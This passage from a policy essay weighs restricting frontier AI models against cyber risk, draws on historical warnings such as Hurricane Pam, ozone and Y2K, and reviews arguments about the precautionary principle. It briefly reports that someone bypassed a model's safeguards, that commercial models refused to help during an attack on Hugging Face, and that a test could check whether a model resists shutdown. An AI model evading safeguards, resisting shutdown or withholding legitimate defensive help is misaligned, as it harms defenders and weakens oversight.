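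This is good news, but it is weak evidence that the head start helped. The figures cover the first half of 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, so most attackers did not yet have a comparable open model. They also cover only published flaws, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws its models had found. A fair test would compare attacks on software the partners had repaired with attacks on similar software they had not repaired, both before and after August.

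The security company Recorded Future (2026) concluded that most of the AI-enabled attacks it saw in the first half of the year added to existing methods instead of replacing them with fully autonomous ones. But attackers are getting faster. Joos reports that the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of publication for half of the flaws they exploit, down from 120 a year earlier. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month. If organisations still take 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, many had not yet fixed these when the attacks began.

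They also have more flaws to fix. Epoch AI (2026) found that notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A published flaw usually comes with a patch, so publishing flaws makes software safer in the long run. But until users install the patch, they are at greater risk than before, because attackers now know where to look.

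### Defenders without access

About 200 organisations eventually joined Project Glasswing, out of the millions that run software worth attacking. Commey's main objection to restricting a model is that it may delay ordinary defenders more than capable attackers. A state agency or a large criminal group can get around the restriction by theft or distillation, but a small hospital cannot. In his illustrative figures, capable attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. After a year of restriction, 39 per cent of the attackers would still lack a substitute (*e*^(−0.95)), compared with 50 per cent of the defenders (*e*^(−0.70)). Releasing the model would therefore give new access to a larger share of defenders than of capable attackers.

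The conclusion depends on how fast attackers and defenders find substitutes, and nobody has measured either rate. If defenders found them faster, the conclusion would reverse. It also leaves out opportunistic attackers with little money or skill, whom Commey includes elsewhere in his model. They have few other routes to a capable model, so an open release would give them almost everything a restriction had kept from them. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends partly on how much damage these attackers would do.

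A restriction can easily shut out defenders, as one did in June. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the American Department of Commerce told Anthropic on 12 June to get a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners working in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department exempted certain trusted partners on 26 June, and international users regained access to Fable, the more widely available model, on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Defenders thus lost at least two weeks of a head start of about four months, and the restriction did not delay attackers who were working on a substitute.

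Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a lasting problem for any country that depends on another country's models, because the government that controls a model can withdraw it in days. Commey suggests that operators of critical infrastructure keep a vetted model on their own machines, in case commercial models refuse to help during an attack, as they did when Hugging Face was attacked in July.

Access alone would not have helped everyone, though. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money, run old systems and can't make much use of AI defences even when they are available. CSIS names small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects among the weak points of American cybersecurity, and wants Congress to pay for some of their repairs. Anthropic had already searched for flaws on behalf of open-source maintainers, and most of those it reported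 still went unrepaired. A maintainer with no time to write repairs would gain little from a model that finds more flaws. In Commey's terms, such a defender needs a higher μ, which a more generous release policy would do little to provide.

Many useful defences don't require a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, software missing security updates, and systems that anyone could reach from the internet. The Five Eyes agencies advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace equipment its maker no longer supports, limit who can log in, and practise recovering from an attack, and acknowledged that none of this was new. A water utility with one part-time technician could disconnect a pump controller from the internet in an afternoon,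 but replacing the controller might take years.

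## What became of earlier warnings

Much of the Five Eyes agencies' advice in 2026 was old, and many organisations had still not followed it. Earlier warnings about floods, chemicals and computers give some evidence of how often people have failed to act on correct warnings, and how often they have wasted money acting on mistaken ones.

### A rehearsal for Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 American officials and planners rehearsed their response to an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, Pam flooded New Orleans, killed 67,000 people and left at least 200,000 others in need of evacuation. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) puts the death toll at more than 1,500 and the devastated area at 90,000 square miles, about the size of the United Kingdom.

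The report's chapter *Hurricane Pam* traces what planners did in the years before the storm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1998 | Hurricane Georges heads for Louisiana and veers away at the last moment |
| August 2000 | Louisiana asks the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan; FEMA does not respond |
| October 2001 | FEMA pays a contractor $97,000 to gather information |
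| July 2004 | The Pam exercise takes place |
| September 2004 | Organisers postpone a follow-up session because FEMA cannot find $15,000 for travel |
| Late July 2005 | Participants meet to plan transport |
| 27 August 2005 | A contractor delivers a draft transport plan |
| 29 August 2005 | Katrina reaches land |

Most of the lead time went on deciding to fund the exercise. Louisiana requested it almost four years before it took place, but a 120-page draft plan was ready three weeks after it began. The organisers had dropped six subjects to save money, including evacuation before the storm, which they thought other plans already covered.

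The worst gap was transport for people rescued after the storm. A month before Katrina, participants judged that part of the planning less than 10 per cent complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The planners wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall, which was about when the draft transport plan arrived.

The Pam plan was unfinished but still helped during Katrina. Rescuers followed it by carrying people to the nearest dry ground, from which others were supposed to take them to medical stations. Thousands reached dry ground, but many then waited for days without food or water because nobody had arranged the next stage. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Collins blamed the delays and cuts for the lack of further plans, while state and local officials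 said that ideas from the exercise had reduced the damage.

FEMA had by then committed about $1.5 million to Pam. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered using its own money to cover gaps as small as the $15,000. Even a finished plan would not have kept the water out, because the organisers set out to plan the response to a flood rather than prevent one. The government had started improving the city's levees after a hurricane in 1965, but the completion date had slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008.

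The warning was right about the kind of disaster, but Pam's projected death toll was roughly forty times Katrina's actual toll. Two days before landfall, a FEMA briefing predicted that Katrina would be worse than Pam. An earlier planning document had suggested 5,000 deaths, which was much closer.

### Why voters reward the rescue

Politicians may neglect preparation because voters give them no credit for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, it looked at federal spending in the county over the previous three years on disaster relief, such as payments for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. It compared each county with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country, and allowed for disaster damage and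 the county's previous vote.

When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points in the county. On average, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Counties that had supported the president's party also received more relief, so votes and spending influence each other, and a study of this kind can't fully separate the two effects.

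Preparedness nevertheless appeared to be an excellent investment. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by an estimated 0.105 per cent. The spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and the damage $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Including the benefits in later cycles, Healy and Malhotra estimated a total return of about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 per cent annual interest and preparations that lose 6 per cent of their value each year. That return is higher than the average ratios in the engineering studies of disaster prevention.

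The estimate of $7.37 saved for each dollar spent is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $1.60 to $13, though even the lowest value is more than the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to save less, since governments probably do the most urgent ones first. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

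One likely reason for the voters' indifference is that successful prevention is hard to see. People who receive a relief payment know what it is worth, but to value a levee that kept their street dry, they would have to know how deep the water would have been without it. If no storm comes, the levee looks like a waste of money, and if one comes and the levee holds, people may conclude that the storm was not very dangerous.

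Healy and Malhotra suggested this explanation but did not test it directly. They found that voters ignored even preparations that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about which president deserves the credit is probably not the main cause. Another possible explanation is that people like receiving money. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending did. Gasper and Reeves (2011), who studied elections from 1970 to 2006, found that voters reacted much more to what officials did about severe weather than to the damage itself.

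Preparation can become popular when people notice it. In the late 1990s, FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each through a well-publicised programme, Project Impact. Compared with 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 per cent better in 2000 in the counties involved than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. The programme reportedly helped to limit the damage there.

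A disaster can also make prevention popular for a while. The year after Katrina, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, with support even in counties that would gain little from it. Experts were already warning about California's levees before the storm.

### The ozone layer

Governments acted on a warning about the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFCs and later a full phase-out.

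A presentation for the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action since the 1987 Montreal Protocol will avoid 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. CFCs also warm the climate, and the presentation values the avoided emissions at €2,150 billion over two decades, based on 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent at €10 a tonne. Such figures depend on estimates of what would have happened without the treaty, because nobody can identify a person whose cancer it prevented.

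Most of the world acted on CFCs only after the damage had begun, although people often cite the Montreal Protocol as a triumph of foresight. The Antarctic ozone hole was much worse than the theory had predicted. Governments had time to act on this evidence only because the harm built up over years and was reversible. The reversal is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone to recover until around the 2060s. The early theory still saved time, because when the hole appeared, researchers already had CFCs as a possible cause to investigate. The treaty started fairly modestly and became stricter as the evidence and the substitutes for CFCs improved, which made it easier for governments to agree before they knew everything.

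### The year-2000 fault

For decades programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers could mistake 2000 for 1900 and malfunction. This threat was far easier to foresee than most, because everyone knew when it would arrive and an engineer could set a test machine's clock forward to see what failed.

Even so, with ten months left, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told other senators that it could not predict what the fault would do because "the data simply does not exist". Governments and companies repaired their systems anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives an official estimate of $114 billion in US spending on repairs between 1995 and 2001, more than half of it in 1998 and 1999.

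Estimates of worldwide spending on Y2K fixes vary widely. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) cites an estimate of $200 billion from John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, while Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* gives $300 billion to $500 billion.

The new year brought few serious failures. The Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000), but Slate complained that the report avoided looking deeply into whether the money had been well spent. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a House subcommittee concluded that the federal government's $8 billion had not been wasted, reasoning that private companies had also spent heavily. This is weak evidence, because the companies had heard the same warnings as the government and could have made the same mistake.

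Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Both points are reasonable, so the comparison suggests that some of the American spending achieved little but does not show how much.

The dispute is about which repairs were worth making in advance. A company could have fixed a faulty payroll program in January, and some wages would have been late. A fault in a hospital or power station might have killed someone before it was fixed. Spending heavily on hospital and power station systems would have been sensible even if most of the spending on systems like payroll was unnecessary.

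### Counting false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a collection of cases in which authorities had ignored early warnings. The agency also looked for false alarms but found none strong enough to include. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency named the year-2000 computer bug as a possible case for later study.

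Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's second collection, published in 2013. They used the literature and interviews to gather 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, though the year-2000 fault was not among them. They accepted a case only if a regulator had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67 to 95 per cent, that the risk was not real.

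| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

In the swine flu case, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. The other three false alarms, also American, led to warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned as severely as before. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that authorities err far more often by doing too little.

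Their figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Of the 32 cases they considered settled, 4 were false alarms, or 12.5 per cent. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56 per cent.

The test also makes a false alarm very hard to prove. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If proof of safety is that rare, most unfounded warnings will stay in the unsettled group indefinitely.

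The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a related objection to an earlier version of the study. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argued that the researchers had labelled uncertain risks as real even where nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. He thought such criteria could explain why the study found so few false alarms.

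The verdicts also come from people who favour precaution, writing for an agency whose collections are about the harm done by ignoring warnings. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries deliberately spread claims of over-regulation. That may be true, but it also gave them a reason to doubt the claims they were judging. To their credit, they published the whole list so others can repeat the work, and admitted that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

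The count leaves out two kinds of serious mistake. British parents who refused the MMR vaccine acted on a false warning, but their case isn't counted because no regulator acted on that warning. A regulator can also spend far too much guarding against a real but small risk, and such a case would appear in the table's first row.

The 88 cases can't show what share of all warnings were false. They came from published complaints, most of them in a handful of works by critics of regulation, so they leave out mistaken precautions that nobody wrote about and justified ones that nobody disputed. The critics' argument still looks weak if they picked their best examples and only a few hold up.

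### Which warnings people remember

Even a neutral judge would struggle to work out that share from history, because most combinations of threat and response look alike afterwards.

| | Defenders act | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | Nothing happens if the defence works | Disaster |
| The threat is not real | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are about real threats. Defenders can't tell which threats are real, so they act on half of the real warnings and half of the false ones, and their defences work nine times out of ten. The 10 real threats they ignore cause disasters, and so does 1 of the 10 they prepare for. A historian who studies the 11 disasters will find that experts correctly warned of each one, and may conclude that people should listen to experts more.

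Of the 50 defences, 9 prevented a disaster and 40 were unnecessary. No disaster followed any of these 49, so an accountant who studies the 50 cannot tell the two groups apart and may conclude that experts exaggerate. The historian is studying the same experts, who were right 20 per cent of the time.

The Hurricane Pam exercise is famous because Katrina followed it. If Katrina had veered away at the last moment, as Georges did in 1998, few people outside Louisiana would remember the exercise, and some of those who did might call it a waste of $1.5 million. The agency's first collection has the same bias towards warnings that came true, because its editors deliberately chose cases in which a warning went unheeded and harm followed.

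### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with a complete list of warnings, such as all those one agency issued in a given decade, and the researchers would have to compile it without knowing how each case ended. Each warning would need a stated harm, a probability and a date. Forecasting tournaments already work this way, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute could show that its panels had expected AI progress to come later than it did. The researchers would also need a list of disasters that nobody had predicted, because otherwise an agency could score well by warning only about obvious dangers.

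The judges should require equally strong evidence to call a threat real or unreal, and they should include people who disagree about precaution. They should also compare how much harm was predicted with how much occurred. The warning about Pam would pass a test of only whether the disaster came, but an official deciding how much to spend would want to know that the predicted death toll was forty times too high.

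The hardest requirement to meet is a comparison with similar places where nobody acted. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because funding and damage varied across thousands of counties. After the year-2000 fault, researchers could have compared repaired systems with similar ones that their owners had not repaired.

No such comparison is possible for a threat to the whole world, because there is no second world in which people ignored the warning. Researchers can still test the mechanism behind a warning, as engineers did when they set clocks forward on test machines and chemists did when they measured chlorine compounds over Antarctica. Such tests can show that a threat is real while there is still time to act, but engineers who saw a test machine fail still could not say how much damage the fault would do across the economy.

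## Objections to acting on anticipated harm

People can agree that a warning is well founded and still disagree about whether to act on it. Lawyers and philosophers have argued most about the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. An early form of the principle entered German environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents included some version of it.

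### Precautions carry risks too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) rejected the strong form of the principle, under which regulators restrict an activity even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argued that it "leads in no direction at all" because restrictions also create risks. *A Concluding Note* (2005), the end of his book *Laws of Fear*, gives examples such as rules that lead companies to use less safe substitutes or that make energy much more expensive.

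An obvious precaution against AI-assisted attacks on a power grid is to disconnect its control system from the internet. But engineers then can't reach the system remotely when a storm brings down the lines, which could prolong a blackout. A grid operator that refused to risk causing or prolonging a blackout could neither disconnect the system nor leave it connected.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equivalent gains, they trust nature more than new technology, and they worry about plane crashes more than heat waves because crashes come to mind more easily. With AI, a break-in by runaway agents is much easier to picture than the patients who would die waiting for a drug that a delayed model might have helped discover.

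The 1992 Rio Declaration has a milder version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a dilemma posed by critics, who argue that the mild version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong version contradicts itself.

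Some defenders reply that the principle should apply only to harms supported by a minimum amount of evidence. Steel points out that this doesn't help if the precaution's own harms also meet the minimum. Suppose the operator ignores any chance of a blackout below 1 per cent. If leaving the controls connected has a 5 per cent chance of causing a blackout and disconnecting them has a 2 per cent chance, the principle still forbids both.

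Steel would adjust the principle to each case and then test it. Each version must specify a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. The precaution passes if the version that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Regulators should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that pass. The operator could adopt the rule "if there is evidence that a practice could black out the whole country for weeks, choose a feasible alternative". Leaving the controls exposed might do that much damage, while disconnecting them could at worst prolong a local outage, so the rule clearly favours disconnecting them. The test can also rule out a precaution, and Steel's example is preventive war, as in Iraq in 2003. If every version of the principle that recommends the war also recommends against it, the principle can't justify the war.

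Sunstein accepts narrower principles of this kind. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he supports precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic, partly because politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He and Steel agree that some early action is justified, and differ mainly about how far a general principle can guide it.

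Maximin, choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, is one candidate for a more exact rule. An article in Lawfare argues that it suits AI because regulators can't yet quantify the costs and benefits, and the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

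Steel mentions an alternative to maximin called minimax regret, which means choosing the option that could fall least far short of the best available. The two rules can give different answers. Suppose a defence costs 15 and would prevent damage of 20. Maximin favours buying it, because a buyer loses at most 15 and a non-buyer could lose 20. Minimax regret favours not buying, because a buyer who faces no real threat ends up 15 worse off than necessary, while a non-buyer who faces a real one ends up only 5 worse off than necessary. If the damage is more than 30, both rules favour buying, so the choice between them matters little for severe harm. But neither rule takes account of probability, so both would recommend the same defence against a threat with a one-in-a-billion chance of being real.

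Steel's approach avoids this by matching the precaution to how plausible and how severe the threat is. It still depends on what counts as a catastrophe. In his review of Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Neil Manson complains that Steel leaves the word undefined. Steel treats climate change as potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he does not treat a carbon tax that might cost 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050 the same way. Manson asks how anyone is supposed to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.

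This gap matters for AI. Someone who expects advanced models to cure major diseases could call a long halt in development a catastrophe, and the halt would then fail Steel's test. It would pass for someone who expects little from the models. But hardly anyone would call it catastrophic to delay a release by a few weeks for testing. Sunstein's objection therefore remains serious for drastic precautions but is weak for modest ones.

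In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests a way to reintroduce probability. He writes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Under the earlier cost condition, a complete defence that costs 15 is worth buying against a loss of 1,000 if the probability of the loss is above 1.5 per cent, and against a loss of a million if it is above 0.0015 per cent. Applying this rule requires someone to be able to tell such tiny probabilities apart.

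### Probabilities nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no forecaster can justify to a sceptic a probability of human extinction caused by AI. They consider three ways to try. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do for large asteroids using the frequency of small impacts and the physics of explosions, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on forecasters' own judgements, which differ enormously.

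The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, produced the estimates below of the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100. The last column, added for illustration, shows the most anyone should pay for a defence that would completely prevent a loss of 1,000, if that loss had the stated probability.

| Estimate | Probability | Most the defence is worth |
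|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 3.8 |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 10 |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 30 |
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 120 |

The superforecasters' 25th percentile was too close to zero to read off the published chart. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

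Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't settle which forecaster to believe. They imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Her mistake affects only one question in a hundred, so luck on the other questions hides it. To be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster will score higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another.

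Their conclusion that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks is too strong. A judge could test for it by asking only about rare events. If a forecaster correctly gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If none did happen, those few hundred questions would be enough to cast doubt on her estimates. But they are right that such a test would not show whether her skill carried over to extinction by AI, because none of the events would resemble it.

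Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is dangerously powerful are more likely to study it, and one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event impossible if it then happens. But forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Participants in the same tournament badly underestimated how soon AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad. A later panel overestimated how much language models would help novices in a laboratory, but neither error is much evidence about the risk of extinction.

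The political part of their case is more persuasive. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the release of open-weight models, developers and users suffer a definite loss, and they are entitled to a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

The usual reply is that doing nothing also depends on an estimate. A government that declines to spend 15 on the defence in the table is acting as if the probability were below 1.5 per cent, and has no better evidence for that than anyone has for 3 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a reader asked under the essay how they could be so confident of this if all such estimates are unreliable. They hold that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their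 numbers. This is a reasonable argument against bans, but a weaker one against spending on hospitals or vaccines, which restricts people only through their taxes.

Some measures are also worthwhile on nearly any estimate. In the table, a defence that costs 2 would be worth buying on all five estimates, and one that costs 15 only on the highest two. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Backup power meets the second condition because storms alone justify most of its cost, but a test for whether a model would resist being shut down fails it, because the test would have little use if the danger were imaginary. A government that applied this condition strictly would never buy a defence that is useful only against AI, even a cheap one.

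In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) offers policymakers a better question than "how likely is it?". The paper starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and up to four could. Someone asked for a single probability of rolling a star might say one in three, based on the sides already seen, but that number wouldn't show how much is unknown.

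Two experts who both put the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent may mean different things. One may think the evidence is complete and a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The other may think that 0.1 per cent of the evidence is known and points to catastrophe, 0.3 per cent is known and points against it, and the remaining 99.6 per cent is unknown. In both cases, the ratio of known evidence for catastrophe to known evidence against it is one to three. A policymaker would have reason to buy a defence after hearing from the first expert, but should probably pay for research first after hearing from the second. Lohn therefore suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for the harm and how strong it is against it.

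This gives no guidance when nearly everything is unknown. But extinction is the extreme case, and many of the threats that concern defenders are easier to estimate. A utility, for example, can decide whether to harden its controls without estimating the probability of human extinction. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough to compile statistics on, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI's progress on practical tasks.

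### When "if" becomes "is"

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit he saw in writing on nanotechnology ethics. A writer begins with a legitimate conditional, for instance that if people ever conquered ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. The writer later drops the "if" and accuses anyone who doubts the research will soon succeed of complicity in murder. Nordmann thought ethical concern was a scarce resource and that this habit wasted it on remote possibilities while present developments went unexamined.

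With AI, it is easy to mistake a possible danger for a present one. If a model could guide a novice through making a virus, the danger would be severe. But Active Site's trial suggests that anyone who took OpenAI's "on the cusp" statement to mean that its models already gave novices such help was mistaken.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely, even though it cannot raise the scenario's probability. In an experiment from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated an earthquake in California that caused a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first. A scenario for an AI catastrophe may need five things to happen in turn. If each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening is only 33 per cent.

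*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a focus on existential risk distracts from harms people can observe today. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments on AI risk with 10,800 people. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. These findings are about public opinion and don't show how researchers divide their time or governments their budgets. Time and money are limited in a way that worry may not be.

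The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She agreed that ethicists should not waste their attention, but thought a rule against speculation was a poor way to prevent this, because it would allow trivial questions about existing technology and exclude important ones about future technology. How much attention a question deserves depends on the stakes and on what thinking about it could achieve, as well as on how likely the scenario is.

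Her reply applies particularly well to threats with long lead times. In 1994 a quantum computer that could break encryption was pure speculation, but if cryptographers had refused to think about it until engineers built one, they would have had nothing to replace RSA with. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further for frontier AI, where nobody can list everything that might go wrong. It recommends systematically inventing plausible catastrophes, then estimating the losses and probability of each. The estimates are meant to ensure that the catastrophes are still treated as hypothetical, though all of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections will apply to the probabilities for the least familiar scenarios.

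If-then commitments also keep a predicted danger conditional. A developer that promises a safeguard once a model reaches a threshold can prepare for the danger without claiming that it has arrived. However, Anthropic found that its tests could not establish whether its models had crossed a biological threshold. In such a case the company has to decide whether to act as though they had, and Nordmann's distinction between possible and present dangers, though correct, doesn't settle that decision.

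### Resilience instead of anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a classic case against anticipating harm in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and that money spent preparing for the wrong ones is unavailable when a real one arrives. He preferred to let people try new things, learn from small failures and build up general resources such as wealth and knowledge. He accepted anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew how to prevent it.

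Whether specific defences are better than general ones depends on how well threats can be predicted. Suppose a government faces 100 possible threats, all equally likely and equally damaging. It can afford either complete defences against 10 of them or general measures that cut the damage from any of them by 30 per cent. The specific defences would prevent 10 per cent of the expected damage, a third as much as the general measures. If forecasters can shorten the list to 20, the specific defences would prevent 50 per cent and become the better choice. The two options are equally good when the list has about 33 threats.

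Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply a similar preference to AI in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, including limits on which products companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan identify three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of anticipated harm rather than harm that has occurred. It places the burden on people who are not directly responsible, such as the makers and honest users of a tool that criminals might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. An intervention needn't have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

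The best historical example supporting these objections is encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The restrictions also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weakened encryption that companies had built for export two decades earlier.

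Encryption is mainly a defensive technology, though, so restricting it was bound to hurt defenders. A model that can build exploits helps both sides, and Landolt and colleagues estimate that better models have sped up attackers more than defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a closer comparison with fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people at finding flaws for years, and they became a standard defensive tool even though anyone can download them. But a fuzzer only produces a crash to investigate, and it still took a skilled person to turn that crash into a break-in, which the newest models can now do as well.

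Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about time is stronger. Open-weight models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restricting access can't delay the spread of a capability by more than that. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open releases and even paid access to hosted models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck. Governments also didn't have to rebuild nuclear controls every few years, whereas they would need new controls for the dual-use technologies that follow AI.

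The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 shows that this is a practical concern. The order led Anthropic to disable its Mythos and Fable models for everyone, including defenders who had done nothing wrong, so it had at least the second mark.

Toner shares the worry about liberty but still sees a use for short delays. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She thinks that trying to do this indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls and would still fail, but that a limited delay is worth having if people use it to strengthen their defences. Her suggestions, which she offers as a non-expert's sketches, include training critical infrastructure operators, stockpiling protective equipment and developing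 antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

At least on misuse, the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that evaluating models before release could give defenders more time. Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two.

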